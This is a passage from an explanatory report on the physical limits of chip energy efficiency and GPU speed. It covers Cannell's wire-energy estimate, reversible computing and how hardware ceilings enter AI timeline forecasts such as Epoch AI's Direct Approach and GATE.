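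Ignoring leakage is also harder to justify at low voltage. Even an ideal transistor needs 0.06 volts for each tenfold change in current, so at 0.1 volts the on current can be at most about 46 times the off current. Two earlier studies found that circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because below that they lose more energy to leakage than they save on switching. The most optimistic part of the distribution combines very low voltage with negligible leakage, and a chip probably could not have both.

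### Cannell's estimate

A separate estimate by Jacob Cannell, in the essay *Brain Efficiency*, leaves much less room for improvement. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about 1 nm long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that each segment must use the minimum energy for a reliable bit. At 1 volt, this comes to 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). A lower voltage and complex error correction might reduce this to 10 femtojoules.

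At 1 volt, Cannell's estimate is within a factor of two of what Ho and colleagues' formula gives with today's capacitance. At 0.1 volts, their formula gives 2 femtojoules per millimetre, a fifth of Cannell's estimate, because energy falls with the square of the voltage in their model but in direct proportion to it in Cannell's.

Readers of the essay disputed whether wires must lose energy in this way. One pointed out that copper Ethernet cables use less energy per bit per metre than Cannell's lower figure, despite using 2.5 volts. The example doesn't transfer well to chips. A signal travels through a cable as a wave, so the sender doesn't have to charge the whole length for each bit. The thin wires on a chip have too much resistance for signals to travel this way.

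Cannell concludes that GPUs are one to two orders of magnitude from their limit, and probably closer to one. Ho and colleagues estimate 2.3 orders of magnitude. Most of the disagreement comes from how much switching they assume. Cannell assumes that half of all transistors switch in every clock tick, while Ho and colleagues assume a tenth. The lower figure means that each switch uses five times as much energy today and so has five times as much room to improve. In Ho and colleagues' middle estimate, an operation also needs only about a third as many switches as it uses on the H100. Together, these differences would raise Cannell's tenfold room for improvement to about 150-fold, close to their estimate of 207-fold.

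Cannell's essay is mainly about the brain, which it estimates does 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second on about 10 watts. The essay argues that if GPUs are near their limits and brains use about 30 times less power for similar work, brains must be near theirs. Cannell infers that machines could match the brain's efficiency only near the end of conventional hardware progress, leaving little room for a sudden jump in hardware afterwards. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to the essay, rejects its analysis of the brain. The ceiling from Ho and colleagues also leaves more room for hardware to improve, because when converted to 8 bits it is 12 to 120 times the brain efficiency implied by Cannell's figures.

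Other readers objected that energy is too cheap to be the deciding constraint. One argued that an AI system could use thousands of times as much energy per computation as a person and still be worth running if it was much more capable.

### Chips outside the model

The ceiling applies only to chips that work much like today's. Ho and colleagues exclude analog computing, which represents numbers with continuous quantities such as currents, as well as optical connections, computing inside memory and reversible computing.

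Analog chips may offer little advantage where precision matters. Each extra bit of precision needs about four times as many electrons, and Cannell estimates that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes at least 1e-15 joules. The digital limit at 8 bits is about the same. Optical connections can save energy over long distances, but the wavelength of light is too long for them to replace the dense, short wires on a chip. Computing inside memory looks more promising because it reduces the energy used to move data over long distances, which the 2023 model leaves out. Cannell estimates that keeping the connection weights in place would cut this energy about 10,000-fold for a network the size of a brain.

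Reversible computing would avoid the Landauer limit, which applies only when a chip erases information. An ordinary chip charges a wire or transistor and then discards the energy as heat. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each step backwards, which lets it recover much of that energy. The slower the chip runs, the more energy it recovers. This could suit AI because its calculations run in parallel, so an operator can use more chips at lower speed and still save energy overall (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

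At 2023 prices, running twice as many chips at half speed would cost far more than it could save. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Slow reversible chips would be worthwhile only if hardware became much cheaper relative to power, or if their lower heat allowed large savings elsewhere.

The start-up Vaire Computing, founded in 2021, has built a test chip called Ice River. In August 2025 the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder circuit, which matches a saving of about 30%, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The chip processed data at 500 MHz, roughly a quarter of the H100's clock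 speed.

Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, that the company deliberately kept the logic simple and planned to concentrate on logic in its second chip. Vaire thinks production chips are possible this decade, according to AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, while Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes its early silicon as a proof of concept. The gain so far, a factor of 1.41, is small. Conventional AI chips improve by about that much in a year at the current trend. Vaire obtained its gain on a 22 nm process, several generations behind the ones NVIDIA uses.

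## How the limits enter forecasts of AI timelines

Many forecasts of advanced AI compare the computing that developers can afford with the computing they would need. Limits on chips affect the first of these:

effective compute = spending × FLOP/$ × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation better algorithms have saved since a base year. If researchers learn to train the same system with half as many operations, each operation counts as two toward effective compute. The forecast date is the first year when effective compute exceeds the assumed requirement.

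Neither physical model gives FLOP/$, so a forecaster who needs it has to combine the speed limit with a GPU's price and working life, or the energy limit with an electricity price.

### Converting the plateau into FLOP/$

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu originally wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to predict. Epoch AI's 2022 report includes only one conversion, which seems to omit the division by price. Assuming constant prices and a three-year life, it gives 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP/$ for GPUs at the plateau. Three years is 9.5e7 seconds, so a GPU running at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s would do 9.5e21 to 9.5e22 operations in total, which matches the published range before dividing by price. At $5,000 per GPU, the result would be 2e18 to 2e19 FLOP/$. At $30,000, roughly what an H100 cost in 2023, it would be 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/$.

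### The Direct Approach model

Of the forecasts, Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach interactive model uses the 2022 projection most directly. It estimates when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The requirement comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's errors to its size and training data. The more computing goes into training, the more text a judge must read to tell the model's writing from an expert's. Epoch AI assumes that AI becomes transformative when a judge would need about a scientific paper's worth of text, with a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Other ways of automating experts' work may need less computing than imitating them, so Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound and shifts its estimates down.

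The table shows the other side of the comparison, using the middle of each range. The 2023 GPU speed is implied by Epoch AI's figures for FLOP/$, price and chip life.

| Factor | Value in 2023 | Growth (OOM a year) | Limit | Room for growth (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on one training run | $61 million | 0.47 | 0.14% of world output, about $165 billion | 3.4 |
| GPU speed, from the 2022 projection | 2e13 FLOP/s | 0.11 | 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s | 0.7 to 1.7 |
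| Hardware specialisation | 1 | 0.10 | 250-fold | 2.4 |
| Chip life | 3 years | varies | 12 years | 0.6 |
| Algorithms | 1 | 0.27 | about 160,000-fold | 5.2 |

Specialisation covers changes such as shorter number formats, better use of memory and more parallel designs. Its growth rate comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The cap of 250 is based on the history of Google's TPUs, chips designed for AI. The first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU of its time that lacked such features, and later versions improved on that by roughly another factor of ten, though smaller transistors contributed to these gains.

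Chip life depends on how fast hardware improves, because owners replace chips sooner when much better ones are available:

life in years = 1.2 ÷ (annual growth in speed + 0.1)

In the model, a chip lasts three years at 30% growth and twelve years when growth stops. Epoch AI calibrated the chip price to $5,000 so that the model would give 4e17 FLOP/$ in 2023, in line with what developers were getting in large training runs. The price is therefore not an estimate of what a top GPU costs.

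With every hardware gain at its limit, the ceiling is:

(1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s) × 250 × 3.8e8 seconds ÷ $5,000 = 2e21 to 2e22 FLOP/$

This is about 5,000 to 50,000 times the 2023 value. The plateau accounts for a factor of 5 to 50, specialisation for a factor of 250, and longer life for a factor of 4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from assumptions that Epoch AI added to the 2022 forecast.

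The 250-fold gain looks optimistic. Developers in 2023 were already using tensor cores and 16-bit formats, so a starting value that matches their actual costs includes those improvements. Moving from FP16 to FP4 makes NVIDIA's Rubin about nine times as fast, so reaching 250 would require a further 28-fold gain. At the top of the range, the plateau and specialisation together give 2.5e17 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 2e17 FP16 operations per second that a 700-watt chip could do at the energy limit Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated.

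The model also leaves out the cost of electricity, which matters more when chips last longer. Over twelve years, a 700-watt chip would use about 74,000 kilowatt-hours, costing about $7,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than the assumed price of the chip, and including it would lower the ceiling by about 60%.

Two formulas in the model's appendix conflict with its text and are probably misprints. One takes the larger of the specialisation gain and 250, so every chip would get at least a 250-fold gain from the start, with no cap. The other calculates chip life from the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's (1.3 when growth is 30%) instead of the growth rate (0.3), so chips would last only about a year, even after progress stopped. For a GPU with 2e13 FLOP/s, the two formulas together would give about 3e19 FLOP/$ in 2023, about 70 times the stated value.

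### How much the plateau changes the forecast

The published results give a median arrival year of 2029. The probability of arrival is 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050, 90% by 2084 and 91% by 2100. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not its authors' overall view.

The median year in which GPU speed levels off is 2033. Transformative AI arrives before then in more than half of the Direct Approach simulations, so the plateau can affect only the later scenarios.

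Even in those, the plateau is not the main cause of the slowdown. With the middle values in the table, effective compute at first grows by about 0.95 OOM a year, or nearly tenfold. Spending reaches its cap around 2030, which removes half of that growth. The plateau then removes another 0.11 OOM a year, leaving about 0.4 from algorithms, specialisation and economic growth. Specialisation adds 0.1 OOM a year and would not reach its cap until 2046, so hardware keeps improving by 26% a year for more than a decade after the plateau.

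The exact level of the plateau matters even less, because the difference between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s is one order of magnitude, equivalent to a little under four years of algorithmic progress at the model's middle rate.

The plateau in GPU speed would matter more if AI arrived later. A sample run in *timelines-direct-approach*, Epoch AI's code repository for the model, gives a median arrival year of 2036, with a 29% probability of arrival by 2030 and 69% by 2050. In that run, most of the probability falls after GPU speed levels off. The run probably differs from the published results because it used older settings. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, which alone could move the forecast by years.

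### GATE and the energy limit

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the energy limit instead of the speed limit. It models an economy in which investment buys computing, computing automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. It measures hardware in FLOP per year per dollar invested.

To set the ceiling, *GATE* starts from the 4-bit energy limit of 5e15 FLOP/J and assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6e8 joules:

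5e15 FLOP/J × 3.6e8 J/$ = 1.8e24 FLOP/$

The paper rounds this to 1e24 and spreads it over ten years, which gives 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar. The starting value is 1e18, so hardware can improve 100,000-fold. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 1e21 to 1e25.

The starting value and the ceiling in this comparison use different number formats. The starting value is based on an H100's FP16 speed of 1e15 operations per second. *GATE* also gives a 16-bit energy limit of 3e14 FLOP/J. Using that limit would lower the ceiling to about 1e22 and the possible improvement to 10,000-fold.

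The starting value and the ceiling also count different costs. The starting value is the H100's annual output divided by its purchase price, ignoring electricity, while the ceiling counts only electricity. A 700-watt chip at the 4-bit energy limit would do about 1.1e26 operations a year, so it would have to cost about $1,000 to reach the ceiling. At the H100's price of $30,000, it would reach about 4e21 operations per dollar. The paper says that other bottlenecks may stop progress before energy does, and gives this as a reason for the wide range.

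These choices have little effect over the next few decades because of how *GATE* approaches its ceiling:

growth rate = underlying rate × (OOMs remaining ÷ OOMs remaining at the start)

The ceiling slows progress gradually from the first year. If the underlying rate stayed at its initial 27.5% a year, hardware would take 29 years to cover the first half of the distance to the ceiling, compared with 21 years without this slowdown. Lowering the ceiling from 1e23 to 1e22 would reduce hardware efficiency in 2050 by less than 30%. In the full model, research spending also changes the underlying rate.

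*GATE* also uses the energy limit to cap the world's total computing. It assumes that chips can release at most 5e22 joules of heat a year, 1% of what the Earth gives off. At the 4-bit limit, this allows about 2e38 operations a year, twenty billion times the 1e28 that *GATE* assumes were available for running AI at the start of 2025.

### Limits beyond present chips

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. They estimate the amount of computation without using prices, by multiplying energy efficiency by the energy available. For the current kind of chip, they use Ho and colleagues' estimate that energy efficiency could improve roughly 200-fold, or about two orders of magnitude.

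For other kinds of chips, they start from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3e20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives 3e19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 OOM above their figure of 1e13 for current chips. The 10- to 100-fold margin that ordinary switches need for reliability would reduce the gap to 4.5 to 5.5 OOM, although reversible computing could in principle go further.

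Davidson and colleagues estimate room for about 20 orders of magnitude of growth, with about 13 from software, 5 from using more energy on Earth, and only 2 from present chip technology. The software estimate is far less certain than the chip estimate because it rests on a comparison with human learning and on guesses about how much better than the brain an algorithm could be. They call the work a rough research note.

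### Forecasts without a hardware ceiling

The AI 2027 scenario, which describes rapid progress towards superhuman AI, extrapolates recent chip trends over a short period. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that performance per unit of chip area will rise by 35% a year and chip production by 65%, so that the world's AI computing grows tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. The constraints on production are advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory. Because the forecast ends in 2027, a physical limit expected around 2030 would hardly affect it.

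Dean expected NVIDIA's Rubin to reach 6e15 FP16 operations per second, six times the H100's speed, but NVIDIA lists it at 4e15. Dean measures total computing by multiplying speed by the number of bits. On that measure, Rubin exceeds the forecast, at about nine times the H100, because NVIDIA favoured shorter formats.

The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the AI 2027 timeline forecasts, allows growth in computing to slow because of limits on chip production, investment and energy supply, but not because of limits on the chips themselves. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software.

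### Whether prices stay fixed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which estimated AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain, assumed that hardware would get cheaper as well as faster. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys (FLOP/$) would double every 2.5 years at first and level off by 2100, after growing by six orders of magnitude. That limit is 10 to 100 times higher than the Direct Approach ceiling, after adjusting for the three-year difference in their starting points.

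Cotra illustrated how a 144-fold gain could arise in the first 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of only 3, and chip designs suited to AI contribute a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from economic changes. When designs change more slowly, manufacturers can spread research costs over more chips, buyers can use each chip for longer, and mass production becomes more efficient. The Direct Approach includes the longer use of each chip but holds the price fixed.

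Readers asked Hobbhahn and Besiroglu how the plateau they predicted would affect the Bio Anchors forecast. Hobbhahn replied that they hadn't put the plateau into that model because it applies to one type of GPU, which manufacturers would probably modify or replace once miniaturisation ended. Hobbhahn expected progress to slow, not stop, but thought a 2.5-year doubling time was probably too optimistic in the long run.

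So far, performance per dollar has improved faster than that. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of about 2.5 years for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and 2.07 years for those that researchers typically used for machine learning.

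The recent rate depends heavily on one generation of chips. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell. But a comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is about 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year.

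Rising chip prices therefore don't show that the Direct Approach was too optimistic about the near term. Before the plateau, its GPU trend and specialisation together raise speed per dollar by 63% a year, which is within the measured range. Epoch AI's measurement also doesn't automatically count gains from shorter number formats, whereas the Direct Approach includes them in specialisation. At 49% growth a year from 2023, chips would reach the combined limit set by the plateau and specialisation between about 2041 and 2047.

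After that, assuming a fixed price is probably too pessimistic. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but priced NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's relatively high profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin even if transistors stopped improving.
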